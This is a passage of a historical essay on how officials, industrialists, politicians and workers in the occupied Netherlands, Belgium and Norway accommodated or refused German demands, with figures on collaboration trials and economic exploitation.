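On 28 August 1940 the Germans secretly told the interior ministry, orally, to stop appointing or promoting Jews. The secretaries-general discussed the order several times, protested, and agreed to apply it in practice, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Removal of Jews from Dutch Government and Public Bureaucracies*. They could hardly have thought it lawful, since the Dutch constitution opened public office to every citizen. But the order did not yet dismiss anyone, and they might have lost their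 own jobs by refusing. On 30 September the ministry passed the order on in a circular.

A week later public employees received a form in the name of the secretaries-general, later known as the Aryan declaration. Employees had to state whether they or their spouses were Jewish, and Jews also had to give the names of their parents and grandparents, their income and their assets. By the end of October the ministries had counted 2,535 Jews in public service, according to the chronicle entry *Ariërverklaring overheidspersoneel*. Protestant churches protested to Seyss-Inquart. *Ambtelijk verzet tegen Jodenvervolging was zeldzaam en opvallend*, in the opinion weekly Wynia's Week, puts the number of civil servants who refused to sign at fewer than ten out of more than 200,000.

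For a non-Jewish clerk, the form was a truthful statement about his grandparents. A clerk who refused alone would lose his salary and protect nobody. The Germans could not have replaced tens of thousands who refused together, but nobody was organising such a refusal and the government in London gave no clear instruction. The judges of the Supreme Court signed. So did most Jewish officials, who knew little about what was coming. Presser (1965) recalls in *Ondergang*, his history of the persecution, that he and his Jewish colleagues at an Amsterdam grammar school first talked about possible dismissal around the summer holidays of 1940, when they had heard only rumours.

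By 3 September 1940, a month before the form went out, the Germans had already drafted an order for the compulsory registration of Jews. In a secret letter of that date, published by the German educational site Lernen aus der Geschichte, the writer worried that the draft covered anyone with even one Jewish grandparent, which went further than the citizenship law in Germany. An official deciding in October whether he could tolerate the form was therefore judging one part of a larger plan that he couldn't see.

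In November the Germans ordered the removal of the Jewish officials, teachers, judges and policemen identified from the forms. This led to the first open protest. On 26 November Rudolph Cleveringa, the dean of law at Leiden, gave a speech against the dismissal of his Jewish colleagues, above all his teacher Eduard Meijers. Students in Leiden and Delft went on strike, and the Germans closed both institutions. Cleveringa spent about eight months in prison. Benjamin Telders, another Leiden lawyer who had protested, died in the Bergen-Belsen camp in 1945. The members of the Supreme Court did not protest publicly when the Germans removed their president, Lodewijk Visser.

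Most departments complied, and the Germans made this easier by proceeding in stages. They first suspended Jewish officials, then formally dismissed them a few months later. Presser describes the suspension as a transition to dismissal, and the dismissal as a transition to something worse. By the time of the dismissals, officials who refused to comply would also have had to explain why they had signed the form that made the dismissals possible.

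On 10 January 1941 the Germans issued the order they had been drafting since the previous summer. It required everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register at the municipal population office, on pain of up to five years in prison. About 160,000 people registered, and there was hardly any organised objection. The Dutch population registers already listed people's religion, so staying away offered little protection, and municipal clerks saw the work as an extension of their daily work. The registers also limit how much the Aryan declaration can have mattered in practice, because the Germans could have used them to find most Jewish officials, though they would still have needed Dutch clerks to do the searching.

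EHRI's *Concept letter by the Dutch Secretary general of the Interior to Reichskommissar* gives in English a draft letter that shows how all this weakened the secretaries-general's influence. In early 1942 the Germans were forcing Jews from Zaandam, Hilversum and Arnhem to move to Amsterdam. The secretary-general of the interior asked Hanns Albin Rauter, the head of the SS and police in the Netherlands, whether Jews elsewhere would also have to move and what the Germans intended to do with them. Rauter told him, very politely, that German and Dutch authorities would no longer discuss the Jewish question and that he should not interfere. The legal reason was that the Germans did not regard Jews as Dutch. The secretaries-general had stayed in office partly to negotiate with the Germans, who now refused to negotiate with them on the gravest matter of the occupation.

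The deportations began in July 1942 and lasted until September 1944. The Germans first summoned Jews by letter for "labour service" in Germany. When too few came, Dutch policemen helped fetch them from their homes. Dutch trains took them to the transit camp at Westerbork and on towards the German border. The churches protested again, and when the Catholic bishops had their protest read out in church, the Germans arrested Catholics of Jewish descent in revenge. A few policemen refused to take part. In March 1943 a group at Grootegast, in the north, would not arrest Jews, and the Germans sent them to the concentration camp at Vught. Other policemen obeyed because they feared the same punishment, believed the story about labour, or had already been carrying out earlier tasks for two years. According to Legion Magazine's *Dutch name 425,000 suspected Nazi collaborators 80 years after Holocaust*,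 102,000 Dutch Jews died in the Holocaust. Compliant officials are only one of the reasons historians give for such a high number.

After the war, Frederiks defended himself by arguing that he had stood in the breach. He could point to several hundred prominent Jews whom the Germans agreed, at his request, to hold separately at Barneveld. The Germans later sent them to Theresienstadt, and nearly all survived. So the lesser-evil argument has some truth for those few hundred people, but it does not justify the help his ministry and the municipalities gave with registration, which made it far easier for the Germans to find everyone else.

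### Colijn's pamphlet and the Nederlandse Unie

Politicians as well as officials had to decide what to expect of a German Europe. In the summer of 1940 Colijn, whose government had written the *Aanwijzingen*, published a pamphlet called *Op de grens van twee werelden* ("On the border between two worlds"). He argued that, barring a miracle, Germany would lead the European continent and the Dutch should adapt. His words carried weight because he was the country's best-known statesman and had been prime minister until 1939. He soon regretted them and spoke out for Dutch independence. The Germans arrested him in 1941, and he died in confinement in Germany in 1944.

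On 24 July 1940 the evening papers announced a new movement, the Nederlandse Unie (Netherlands Union). Its founders were Jan de Quay, a professor, Louis Einthoven, Rotterdam's police commissioner, and Johannes Linthorst Homan, the queen's commissioner in the province of Groningen. All three were critical of pre-war democracy, according to the chronicle entry *Nederlandse Unie gesticht*, and Linthorst Homan wanted to end what he saw as the country's weakness and division. The archive portal Oorlogsbronnen describes their aim as a renewed society built in cooperation with the occupier. The Unie gained 200,000 members within a week and had up to 800,000 at its height, according to TweedeWereldoorlog.nl's *Nederlandse Unie manifesto*, or about one in eleven inhabitants.

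The NSB was far smaller. *Dutch National Socialist Party (NSB) (in numbers)*, from NIOD, the Dutch institute for war studies, gives it about 27,000 members in June 1940 and a peak of just over 75,000 in the third quarter of 1941.

Many of the Unie's members saw joining as a protest against the NSB and the Germans, and they had few other lawful ways to protest. At the start of August 1940, according to New Zealand's Evening Post, Seyss-Inquart had banned all expressions of loyalty to the royal house, including emblems and celebrations of the queen's birthday. Members could still legally sell the Unie's weekly in the street, where they often faced NSB men looking for a fight.

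The founders and the members therefore wanted different things, as events in 1941 help to show. The Germans pushed the three leaders towards a more pro-German line, and many disappointed followers left. If most members had joined because they agreed with Colijn's forecast, a more pro-German Unie should have suited them. But even the leaders would not endorse the German war against the Soviet Union. The Germans restricted the Unie's activities and banned it in December 1941.

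Joining the Unie was still accommodation, because members acted within what the occupier allowed and did nothing to obstruct its rule. Many joined in protest, though, and some went further. In a later account that EHRI has translated, a man from Huizen, east of Amsterdam, traces his underground work to a meeting with one of the Unie's leaders in December 1940. A friend there offered money, and the group went on to help persecuted Jews, victims of the February strike and people in hiding. We can't tell from one man's memory how common this was, but the Unie did legally bring together people who disliked the occupation and might not otherwise have met.

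### Strikes and refusals

The February strike started with violence that people could see. NSB gangs had been attacking Jews in Amsterdam, Jews and their working-class neighbours fought back, and an NSB man died of his injuries. On 22 and 23 February 1941 German police seized more than 400 young Jewish men in the city's Jewish quarter. Shipyard workers were already angry about German plans to send some of them to work in Germany. The underground Communist Party called for a strike, and on 25 February the trams, docks and shipyards stopped. The strike spread to Zaandam, Haarlem, Hilversum and Utrecht. The mayor of Amsterdam threatened municipal workers with dismissal. The Germans declared martial law, killed nine people and fined Amsterdam 15 million guilders. In March they shot three strikers and 15 members of a resistance group. Almost all the young men they had seized died in the Mauthausen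 camp.

The February 1941 strike was one of the very few mass protests in occupied Europe against the persecution of Jews. It took place when Germany looked close to unbeatable, so people did not need to expect a German defeat in order to refuse. The strikers had watched the police beat and drag away people from their own city, and factory workers could see that others were stopping too. A clerk filling in his form alone had not seen such violence and could not see whether others were refusing. No comparable strike followed when the deportations began the next year. By then workers knew the penalty, and the Germans were using summonses and evening arrests instead of round-ups in crowded squares.

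The students' refusal came two years later. In February 1943 resisters shot Hendrik Seyffardt, a retired general who was the figurehead of the Dutch volunteers on the eastern front. The Germans rounded up hundreds of students in reprisal. In March they required every student to sign a promise to obey the laws in force and refrain from any action against Germany. About 85 per cent refused and had to report for labour in Germany. More than 3,000 reported after the Germans threatened their parents, and most of the rest went into hiding.

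Students and civil servants had been asked to sign similar-looking forms, with opposite results. The civil servants' Aryan declaration was a statement of fact, while the students had to promise loyalty to the enemy. Few students had families to feed, and student groups were urging one another not to sign. The students' declaration also came just after the German defeat at Stalingrad. The evidence doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

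The strikes of April and May 1943 involved far more people. In 1940 Germany had released its Dutch prisoners of war as a gesture of goodwill, while keeping the French ones, and this had helped to keep the country quiet. On 29 April 1943 the German commander announced that some 300,000 former Dutch soldiers would have to go back into captivity to work in Germany. Workers at a machine factory in Hengelo, near the German border, walked out the same day. Within two days the strike had reached the Limburg coal mines, the Philips works in Eindhoven and much of the countryside, where farmers poured away their milk rather than deliver it. On 30 April Seyss-Inquart authorised police courts martial and allowed Rauter to depart from existing law, according to a translation of the proclamation in *Poster translation please*, a collectors' forum thread. The Germans executed about 80 people and shot nearly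 a hundred more in the streets, then confiscated the population's radio sets. Only a small fraction of the former soldiers ever went to Germany, but many of the others needed hiding places, ration cards and false papers, and the underground grew quickly to supply them. The labour draft was pushing French families into disobedience in the same months.

The railways had kept running through these strikes and the deportations. On 17 September 1944 Allied airborne troops landed around Eindhoven, Nijmegen and Arnhem, and the government in London broadcast an order for a rail strike to hinder German troop movements. About 30,000 railway employees stopped work, and most went into hiding with money that the underground raised. The last train of Jews had left Westerbork four days before the order. The landings failed to open the way into Germany, and the strike continued until the liberation. The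 Germans ran their own military trains and, as punishment, blocked food shipments to the western cities for about six weeks. The blockade contributed to the famine that winter, along with fuel shortages and a severe frost. About 20,000 people died in the famine.

The rail strike shows that a government in exile, unlike Vichy, could give an order that railwaymen regarded as legitimate and that served the Allies. But it gave that order only when Allied armies had reached the Netherlands, and it had not asked for a strike in 1942, when the same railway was carrying Jews who were being deported. Exile kept Dutch ships and colonies in the war and meant that no Dutch Pétain could endorse collaboration in the name of the state. It did little to make officials refuse German demands in the first three years, because they had been told to use their own judgement and had no minister to tell them when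 they had gone too far.

### The post-war reckoning

After the liberation, the Dutch authorities investigated about 425,000 people for collaboration. The court figures below come from Omroep Brabant's *Was mijn opa fout in de oorlog?*, and the number of dismissed officials comes from *De Jodenvervolging werd geen onderwerp van de ambtenarenzuivering* in Wynia's Week.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
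| People under investigation | about 425,000 |
| Cases before special tribunals | 66,000 |
| Prison sentences | about 50,000 |
| Death sentences | 152 |
| Executions | 40 |
| Officials dismissed by April 1946 | 10,558 |

Anton Mussert, the NSB's leader, was among the 40. Most people who came before a court faced lesser charges, such as NSB membership, according to Reuters' *Dutch online archive identifies suspected WW2 Nazi collaborators*.

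Wynia's Week reports that the post-war reviews of officials left out the Aryan declaration, the registration of Jews, and their arrest and transport, except in cases of excess. Policemen who did go to prison had usually also robbed, extorted or beaten people. If the reviewers had treated signing the declaration or registering Jews as offences, they would have had to judge nearly the whole public service, often including themselves. Among the Unie's leaders, Einthoven became the first head of the domestic security service, Linthorst Homan held high European office, and De Quay was prime minister from 1959 to 1963. Hirschfeld, the former secretary-general, ran the Dutch side of the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid for European reconstruction.

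The investigation files make up the Central Archive of Special Jurisdiction (CABR, from its Dutch initials), which holds about 30 million pages. The law that restricted access expired on 1 January 2025, and the National Archives had planned to start putting the scanned files online. In December 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned that this would break the law, because the files are full of criminal data about people who may still be alive. The minister postponed the plan, and only a searchable list of the suspects' names appeared.

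Many people thought publishing the list without the files was worse than publishing both or neither. The list included people whom nobody had ever seriously investigated, and NL Times reports that Jews murdered by the Nazis were named among the possible collaborators. The National Archives added a warning only after the press noticed. In AP's *Dutch delve into family pasts as the names of accused Nazi collaborators* (2025), Peter Baas describes finding the name of his father Ludolf, a resistance fighter, with no easy way to learn why it was there. Some people used social media to denounce politicians who merely shared a surname with someone on the list.

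The government wants to open the files fully. Blik op Nieuws' *Ministerraad akkoord* reports that in January 2026 the cabinet backed a change to the Archives Act that would allow online publication of records about war, genocide and crimes against humanity. Ministers argued that documents matter more as the last eyewitnesses die. In 2025, 11,274 people reserved CABR files, more than five times as many as in 2024. From February 2026 researchers and relatives could also consult the scanned files at eleven regional archives. The lower house scheduled its vote on the bill for 22 September 2026. European privacy law will still apply if the bill passes. In *Aanpassing Archiefwet maakt archieven niet immuun voor privacywetgeving*, Charles Jeurgens, a professor of archival science, told Hell that the hardest problem is people who appear in the files but were never suspects, such as victims, witnesses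 and suspects' children.

Historians have a different worry, that families will expect a verdict. The Dutch word for having sided with the Germans is *fout*, "wrong", and descendants often come to the archive to ask whether a grandfather was *fout*. Jan Julia Zurné, a historian at Radboud University who studied a thousand police reports and interrogations, warns in *Was opa fout in de oorlog?* (Haverkamp, 2026) that these documents give a false picture of collaborators when people read them out of context. Staff at the regional archive in Den Bosch have seen one reason for this in their own files, some of which end in an acquittal because neighbours had denounced the suspect out of revenge (Omroep Brabant, *Stormloop op oorlogsdossiers BHIC Den Bosch*).

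## Belgium: industry that kept working

Leopold III surrendered with his army on 28 May 1940 and stayed in Belgium, while his ministers were abroad. A German military administration then ruled through the secretaries-general. But a group of bankers and industrialists made the decision that mattered most to Germany, to reopen the factories. They wrote down their reasons and the limits they set, so historians can follow economic accommodation more closely in Belgium than almost anywhere else.

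### The king who stayed

On 25 May the ministers urged Leopold to leave with them and continue the war from France. He refused because, as commander-in-chief, he wanted to share his soldiers' fate, and because he believed the Allies had lost and Belgium's part in the war was over. His father, Albert I, had spent the First World War with the army on a strip of Belgian soil that the Germans never took, but in 1940 no such strip remained. The ministers publicly condemned the surrender. After France fell they considered a settlement with Germany themselves, and Prime Minister Hubert Pierlot did not reach London until October.

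Leopold regarded himself as a prisoner and declined to govern, but he did not stay out of politics. *The Baron de Launoit* (Gillingham, 1974), a study of Belgian industry's wartime policy, describes how in August 1940 Leopold proposed to Eggert Reeder, the chief German administrator, that the industrialist Léon Bekaert become a "super secretary-general". Reeder refused because Bekaert was not representative enough of the Flemings, the Dutch-speaking majority whom the Germans meant to favour. In November Leopold met Hitler and asked about food, prisoners of war and Belgian independence, but obtained almost nothing. Germany released most Flemish prisoners and kept most of the French-speaking ones.

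Unlike Pétain, Leopold never led a collaborating government, but his presence made staying and working look respectable. After the war, Belgians quarrelled so bitterly over his conduct that he gave up the throne in 1951.

### The Galopin doctrine

Before leaving Brussels, the ministers gave a vague mandate to look after the economy to Alexandre Galopin, governor of the Société Générale, the country's largest holding company. A German report called him the uncrowned king of Belgium. Most industrialists in western Europe went back to work in 1940. Galopin was unusual, according to a paper in *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, the proceedings of a congress of military historians, because he formed a committee that set a common policy for industry. The committee defended the policy as the lesser evil in documents that reached the Belgian government in London.

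Galopin's case rested on food and on the memory of the First World War. Belgium depended on imported grain, and the British blockade had cut off overseas supplies. *Norway, Belgium, and Soviet Grain 1940-1941* (Hobson, 2025) describes attempts to get American relief through Herbert Hoover, who had organised the feeding of Belgium in the earlier war. Galopin did not expect that relief to return, so Belgium would have to sell goods to Germany and buy food with the proceeds. During the First World War, many Belgian factories had stood idle. The Germans tolerated the unemployment until 1916, then deported about 120,000 workers. Galopin hoped that men with jobs at home would be safer from deportation.

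The committee told firms working for Germany not to start new product lines, expand their plants, or make arms or munitions, which the penal code forbade them to sell to an enemy. It also set a figure of 6 billion francs a year for exports to Germany, based on the cost of the food Belgium needed. In the summer of 1940, when exports had stopped altogether, this was more of a target than a ceiling.

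Galopin knew that the ban on arms was partly symbolic. He admitted that in a total war crude steel could help the enemy as much as ammunition, but he had to set a limit somewhere, and he thought that making weapons would offend the workers' sense of honour. Still, the arms maker Fabrique Nationale lost its independence when it followed the ban and refused to produce, because the Germans put in their own commissioner. Other firms accepted semi-military orders and delayed them.

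Gillingham thinks the committee's strongest motive was to keep industry in the same hands. Factories that stood idle for years might not recover their markets, but directors who openly sided with Germany could lose everything if the Allies won. Producing for Germany without embracing its cause suited either outcome, which may be why the policy lasted four years while opinion about the likely winner reversed. *L'an 40. La Belgique occupée* (1972), a review of a pioneering history of Belgium in 1940, compares the arrangement to mutual insurance among bankers, company heads, judges and senior officials, in which anyone who kept to the rules of the lesser evil could count on the others' support.

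German economic organisation helped to enforce these rules. On 12 June 1940 the main employers' federation unanimously accepted compulsory industrial groups on the German model, and new offices began rationing raw materials. Where the big holding companies dominated, their own people staffed these offices and could cut off a disobedient firm's supplies. The textile office, by contrast, was run by a Nazi collaborator, and Flanders had many small mills, some of whose owners sympathised with the Germans. A mill owner there who wanted to refuse German orders had much less protection than a steelmaker.

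Baron de Launoit, who led the second most powerful industrial group, bet more heavily on Germany. In the summer of 1940 his steel company, Ougrée-Marihaye, made the Cologne merchant Otto Wolff its sales agent in Germany and much of Europe. The main agreement was to take effect a month after a peace treaty, but no treaty came, and the cartels that distributed German orders bypassed Wolff. German banks also wanted to swap shares with Belgian companies, but their terms were harsh, and by the autumn Britain's survival in the air war had given Belgians more reason to wait. The underground press attacked de Launoit's company, and prosecutors investigated it after the war. Gillingham reports that once the deal had failed, de Launoit tried hard to prove he was as anti-German as anyone.

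### How the limits moved

Germany did not send the food. Gillingham writes that Belgium imported almost no farm produce during the occupation. If exports were meant to pay for food, the committee now had a reason to cut back. Instead, a study it produced in June 1941 recommended roughly doubling the 6-billion-franc figure and substantially loosened the definition of arms. The figure covered only exports, and more than half of what Belgian firms made for the Germans went to German agencies in Belgium and northern France. Over the occupation, Belgian industry delivered about 65 billion francs' worth of goods to German buyers, more than the Belgian state spent in those years.

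The committee could still say that work kept men at home. In March 1942 the Germans introduced compulsory labour inside Belgium, and in October they extended it to work in Germany, a few months before the French labour draft. Large-scale deportations began that November. The economist Fernand Baudhuin, who had attended many of the committee's meetings, argued in 1945 that production had nevertheless limited the deportations. According to Luyten (2019), historians began to examine economic collaboration closely only in the early 1970s, starting with Galopin's policy note of 15 July 1940.

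Gillingham rejects Baudhuin's argument. Until late 1943 different German officials controlled production and labour, so none of them could promise that a factory would keep its workers if it filled an order. Belgian negotiators repeatedly asked for that promise, and the Germans replied that they had no authority to give it. Gillingham adds that production and deportations rose together until the end of 1943. This is weaker evidence than the failed negotiations, because Germany might have taken even more men from idle factories. The negotiations show that the committee was delivering goods in return for protection that no German had agreed to provide.

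The protection came after Albert Speer, the armaments minister, won control of labour policy in late 1943 and chose to keep workers in their own countries. Hitler accepted the change partly because the round-ups were destroying public order in western Europe. The men who went into hiding therefore probably did more to end the deportations than the directors who kept producing.

How far the directors could have refused is still unclear. Gillingham stresses that the German military administration in Belgium never had more than a thousand officials, a fraction of the number in the First World War, and could not run the economy without Belgian help. He adds that output for Germany rose by 16 per cent in 1942 and did not fall in 1943, when Germany's power to coerce was declining. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* puts more weight on resources. About a fifth of Belgian coal went to France,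 Luxembourg and Germany, and shortages of coal and iron ore affected production as much as businessmen's attitudes did. So Galopin's committee could not have set the level of output by itself, but it did choose to raise the limits it had set for itself.

By late 1943 one of the committee's research groups was advising firms to stop taking German contracts, partly to avoid political embarrassment at the liberation. Flemish collaborationists murdered Galopin at his home in February 1944. They hated him for defending the Belgian establishment, whose factories were still supplying Germany.

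### Does conquest pay?

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman argued that a ruthless invader can make industrial societies work for it, contrary to a common belief that nationalism makes modern countries unprofitable to exploit. Belgium in both world wars was among his cases. People in industrial societies depend on wages, ration cards, electricity and central administration, so an occupier that controls these can easily punish disobedience. Peasants who grow their own food are harder to punish this way and have less to take. *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), a Times Higher Education review by Alex Danchev, quotes Liberman's judgement that western Europeans "appeared willing to collaborate indefinitely".

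Liberman estimates overall that a resentful conquered country is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally. If an ally devoted 40 per cent of its output to the war, for example, the conquered country would supply about 20 per cent.

Germany could get factories' output without seizing it. Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War* (2016), explain how it used clearing, a system for settling trade without gold or foreign currency. A German buyer paid marks into a blocked account, and the exporter's central bank then paid the exporter in local money, which it often created for the purpose. Everyone else paid through rising prices, so a company could profit from trade that made its country poorer. Occupation payments like France's had a similar effect. Western European economies boomed from late 1940 until the autumn of 1941 and reached full employment that year for the first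 time since 1929.

Götz Aly claimed that plunder paid for 70 per cent of Germany's war, according to Tooze's *Solicitous dictatorship*. Much of the gap between his figure and other historians' arises because he left German borrowing out of the total. Tooze estimates 25 per cent, and Scherner and White put foreign funds at a quarter to a third of the cost. Klemann's *Exploitation and destruction in Nazi-occupied Europe* (2020) gives 28.6 per cent, including forced labour and goods that Germany seized without payment. His figures for contributions per head, which leave out those two items, vary widely.

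| Territory | Contribution per head to the end of 1944 (Reichsmarks) |
|---|---|
| Norway | 2,379 |
| Netherlands | 1,667 |
| Western Europe, average | 1,170 |
| Bohemia and Moravia (Czech lands) | 1,019 |
| France | 955 |
| Balkans | 420 |
| Eastern Europe | 90 |

Klemann concludes that exploitation fell well short of its potential. The western economies together were nearly as large as Germany's, so he thinks they could have supplied around 40 per cent of what Germany needed for the war. By his figures they supplied about 18 per cent, excluding forced labour and seized goods. That is a little under half of the potential, close to Liberman's estimate, and the two differ mainly on whether half is a lot. Klemann attributes the shortfall to Germany's refusal to share coal and raw materials, above all with France, rather than to sabotage.

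Danchev objects that Liberman defines profit too narrowly. Hitler's conquests helped bring about the coalition that destroyed him, so they were not profitable in any wider sense. Liberman accepts this and limits his claim to what an occupier can extract once it holds a country.

A more damaging criticism, from Brooks (1999) in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, is that Liberman could only study countries that somebody had managed to conquer and exploit, and countries that fall easily may also be easy to rule. Britain might have been far harder to exploit than France. Brooks also doubts that the Soviet Union profited from eastern Europe, since a 1988 report put its subsidies there at $17 billion a year. He argues that conquest has become less profitable among the richest countries because production now spreads across borders and depends more on knowledge.

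Belgium allows a partial check on the first point, because Germany occupied it twice. Liberman finds that the first occupation paid Germany poorly, and attributes this to a lack of ruthlessness. The contrast suggests that a country's willingness to be exploited can change. But the two occupations differed in more than ruthlessness. In the First World War, foreign relief fed Belgians who did not work for Germany, and their king was still fighting on Belgian soil. In 1940 they had neither advantage, and most people thought that Germany had won.

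### The value of labour

Germany's civilian workforce fell from 39 million to 29 million between 1939 and 1944 as the army took more men. Germany could buy goods made in occupied countries or take the workers who made them. Taking workers was quicker but did more damage. Klemann estimates that for every western European the Germans took for labour, two went into hiding, so the local economy lost about three workers for each one Germany gained.

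The labour shortage gave people under occupation some bargaining power. In May 1941 steelworkers around Liège went on strike over food and pay, tens of thousands of others joined them, and the Germans conceded an 8 per cent pay rise. In the Czech lands, whose coal, steel and machinery Germany needed, official rations were higher than elsewhere in occupied Europe, even though the Nazis looked down on Slavs. But usefulness helped people only when the Germans chose to take it into account, and they murdered Jews, including skilled workers, throughout the labour shortage.

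The same shortage also gave Germany a reason to use force, because a trained Belgian fitter worth paying in Liège was also worth abducting to the Ruhr. A ruler that could do without human labour, as a future AI might, would have less reason to do either. Galopin's committee could have put pressure on Germany by organising firms to withhold coal and steel together, but it never did, partly because idle factories would have exposed their workers to the deportations it feared. Belgian industry therefore made little use of its bargaining power before 1942, and by then Germany was taking the workers anyway.

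## Norway: from negotiation to mass refusal

Norwegians fought the German invasion for two months in 1940. That summer, the leaders of the Norwegian parliament asked their king to abdicate and nearly agreed to a government under German supervision. Several of the negotiators later led the resistance. In 1942 most of the country's teachers openly defied the regime that Germany had installed and forced it to back down.

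### The king's refusal and Quisling's coup

Early on 9 April 1940 Curt Bräuer, the German envoy in Oslo, asked the government to give up all resistance. The ministers refused, even though they heard that Denmark had agreed, according to Elverum Folk High School's *History*. They had time to get away because the guns of a fortress in the Oslo fjord had sunk the cruiser *Blücher*, which was bringing troops to seize the capital. The president of parliament, Carl Joachim Hambro, ordered a special train, which left before half past seven with the royal family, the government and about 100 members of parliament on board. That night the members met at Elverum, north-east of Oslo, and authorised the government to safeguard the country's interests until they could meet again. As the Storting's *When dictatorship supplanted democracy* recounts, they passed this Elverum Authorization without a formal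 vote. It gave the government a legal basis to act from exile for the next five years. (The Storting is the Norwegian parliament.)

Vidkun Quisling, a former defence minister, took advantage of the government's flight to announce on the radio on the evening of 9 April that he was now prime minister. His fascist party, Nasjonal Samling (National Unity), had won about 2 per cent of the vote and no seats in the elections of the 1930s. On 10 April Bräuer met King Haakon VII at Elverum and demanded that he appoint Quisling. The king told his ministers that he could not do it and would abdicate if they thought they had to accept. They backed him, and Norwegian troops fought on with British, French and Polish help. The Allies withdrew after the collapse in France, the king and government sailed for Britain on 7 June, and the last Norwegian forces on the mainland surrendered three days later.

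Jacob Worm-Müller, a historian and Liberal politician who later escaped to London, argued on the radio that Quisling's coup had turned Norwegians against Germany. In *Riksrådsforhandlingene I* (Worm-Müller, 1941) he remarked that Quisling had tried for years to unite the nation and had now done it in a few hours. This was wartime propaganda, but it fits the contrast with Denmark, where the king could surrender and keep the elected government. Haakon could surrender only by appointing Quisling, whom hardly anyone had voted for.

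Quisling's government lasted six days because nobody would work for it. The Norwegian Labour Party's *Beretning 9. april–25. september 1940* (1945) describes how he invited leading figures from Oslo's city government and business organisations to meet him. They stayed away, but three trade union officials came, and he assured them that the unions could carry on. On 15 April the Supreme Court, with German consent, replaced him with an Administrative Council of seven respected men to run the civil service in the occupied areas. Employers, bankers, shipowners and unions jointly thanked the court and promised the council their loyal support.

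The trade union confederation gave its members conflicting instructions that spring. Its officials in occupied Oslo told them to stay at their posts, do their duty and obey the law. Its elected leaders, who had gone north with the government, called on workers to drive the enemy out.

### The negotiations of June 1940

Hitler had appointed Josef Terboven, a Nazi party leader from Essen, as Reich Commissioner in April. When the fighting ended, Terboven wanted a Norwegian government to deal with. On 13 June his officials demanded that parliament meet, depose the king and the government, expel the members who had gone abroad and elect new ministers. In return, Hitler would recall the Reich Commissioner and send a plenipotentiary with a small staff, much like the arrangement in Denmark. The Norwegians had until the evening of 17 June to answer. Terboven's negotiator, Hans Dellbrügge, warned that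 if they refused, German officials would take over the ministries the next morning. The Norwegians also understood that Germany might intern all men of military age and send them to Germany.

The Norwegian side consisted of the remaining members of parliament's presidium (its presiding officers), leaders of the four main parties, the unions and the Administrative Council. They offered a Council of the Realm that would govern while the king was away, without deposing him. The Supreme Court declared on 15 June that deposing him would break the constitution. The next day Chief Justice Paal Berg and Bishop Eivind Berggrav, two of the three Norwegian negotiators, gave up that role. Berg later headed the leadership of the home resistance, and Berggrav led the church's opposition to Quisling.

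On 17 June news came that France had asked for an armistice. Virksomme ord's *Riksrådsforhandlingene II*, the text of another wartime talk about the negotiations, describes the news as a bomb, because it made Britain's defeat look imminent. Dellbrügge broke off the talks that evening. After midnight Ingolf Christensen, the chairman of the Administrative Council, went to see him and promised to propose asking the king to step down. On 18 June the presidium accepted this and declared the Elverum Authorization void. It also wrote to Hitler that Norwegians were ready to make peace if he thought the time had come, and asked him to leave open the possibility of offering the throne to three-year-old Prince Harald. In a separate declaration, which became known only in September, it promised to seek a parliamentary vote against the royal house if the king did not comply within 14 days.

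The negotiators were giving up the king and the exiled government to save other institutions. In the University of Oslo's *Norway in 1940*, the historian Øystein Sørensen argues that they wanted to preserve what they could of Norwegian democracy and keep out a purely Nazi regime. If Germany won, as seemed likely that week, the king would never return anyway, and if it lost, Norway would still have been better governed in the meantime. Elias Volan, the acting head of the unions, said that the realities of life sometimes had to count for more than paragraphs of law. He feared that Norway would otherwise get a ruler like Nikolai Bobrikov, the Russian governor-general who had suppressed Finland's self-government around 1900.

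Sørensen adds that Norwegian politicians had learned to trust compromise. Norway had settled its union with Sweden by negotiation in 1814 and ended it peacefully in 1905. But Sweden had kept its agreements, and those negotiating with Germany assumed without much evidence that it would do the same.

The presidium also obtained a secret promise from Dellbrügge to have Quisling sent to Germany, in return for accepting his demand that the new council include a member of Nasjonal Samling. Its members gave their word of honour not to tell even their own parties. Dellbrügge could not keep the promise. On 11 July, Hitler rejected Terboven's attempt to send Quisling into exile, according to the chronology on the private history site WWII Norge. Quisling had influential supporters in Berlin, including Alfred Rosenberg, the Nazi party's ideologist, and Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy.

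In a letter dated 3 July, King Haakon refused to abdicate. Three days later, the Labour Party's national board still approved its negotiators' conduct, unanimously but after much criticism. Like Denmark's ministers, most Norwegian politicians were by then prepared to govern under the occupation if Germany offered acceptable terms.

### Why the talks failed

Terboven and Quisling each visited Hitler early in September, and Hitler decided to keep both men in Norway, according to WWII Norge's *September 1940*. On 7 September Dellbrügge reopened the talks with harsher demands. Terboven would stay, Nasjonal Samling would get three seats on the council instead of one, and the royal house would lose its rights permanently. Dellbrügge said the alternative was direct German rule or a government under Quisling. Two days later the presidium accepted the proposal in principle.

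On 10 September the members of parliament who could reach Oslo in time voted in their party groups, first on whether to accept a deal that removed the king for good, then on one that removed him until the peace treaty. The Labour Party's account gives the figures, with votes in favour first.

| Party | King removed for good | King removed until the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 33–27 | 35–25 |
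| Conservatives | 8–23 | 15–16 |
| Farmers' Party | 8–8 | 16–0 |
| Liberals | 0–20 | 8–12 |
| Others | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Total | 50–80 | 75–55 |

On a further question, 96 members said they would vote for temporary removal if a general majority favoured it, and 34 said they would not. So 21 members who opposed the deal would accept it if most of their colleagues did. The 96 votes exceeded the two-thirds majority Dellbrügge wanted, but Worm-Müller (1941), in *Riksrådsforhandlingene V*, puts the result at about 89 to 55 after the northern members arrived, which fell short of it. He also says that the text on temporary removal was unfinished, and that many members thought they were only recording the fact that the king was abroad. At a dinner a few days later, three loyal members explained the vote in three different ways. The figures are therefore better evidence that members were ready to reach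 some agreement than that they supported any particular one.

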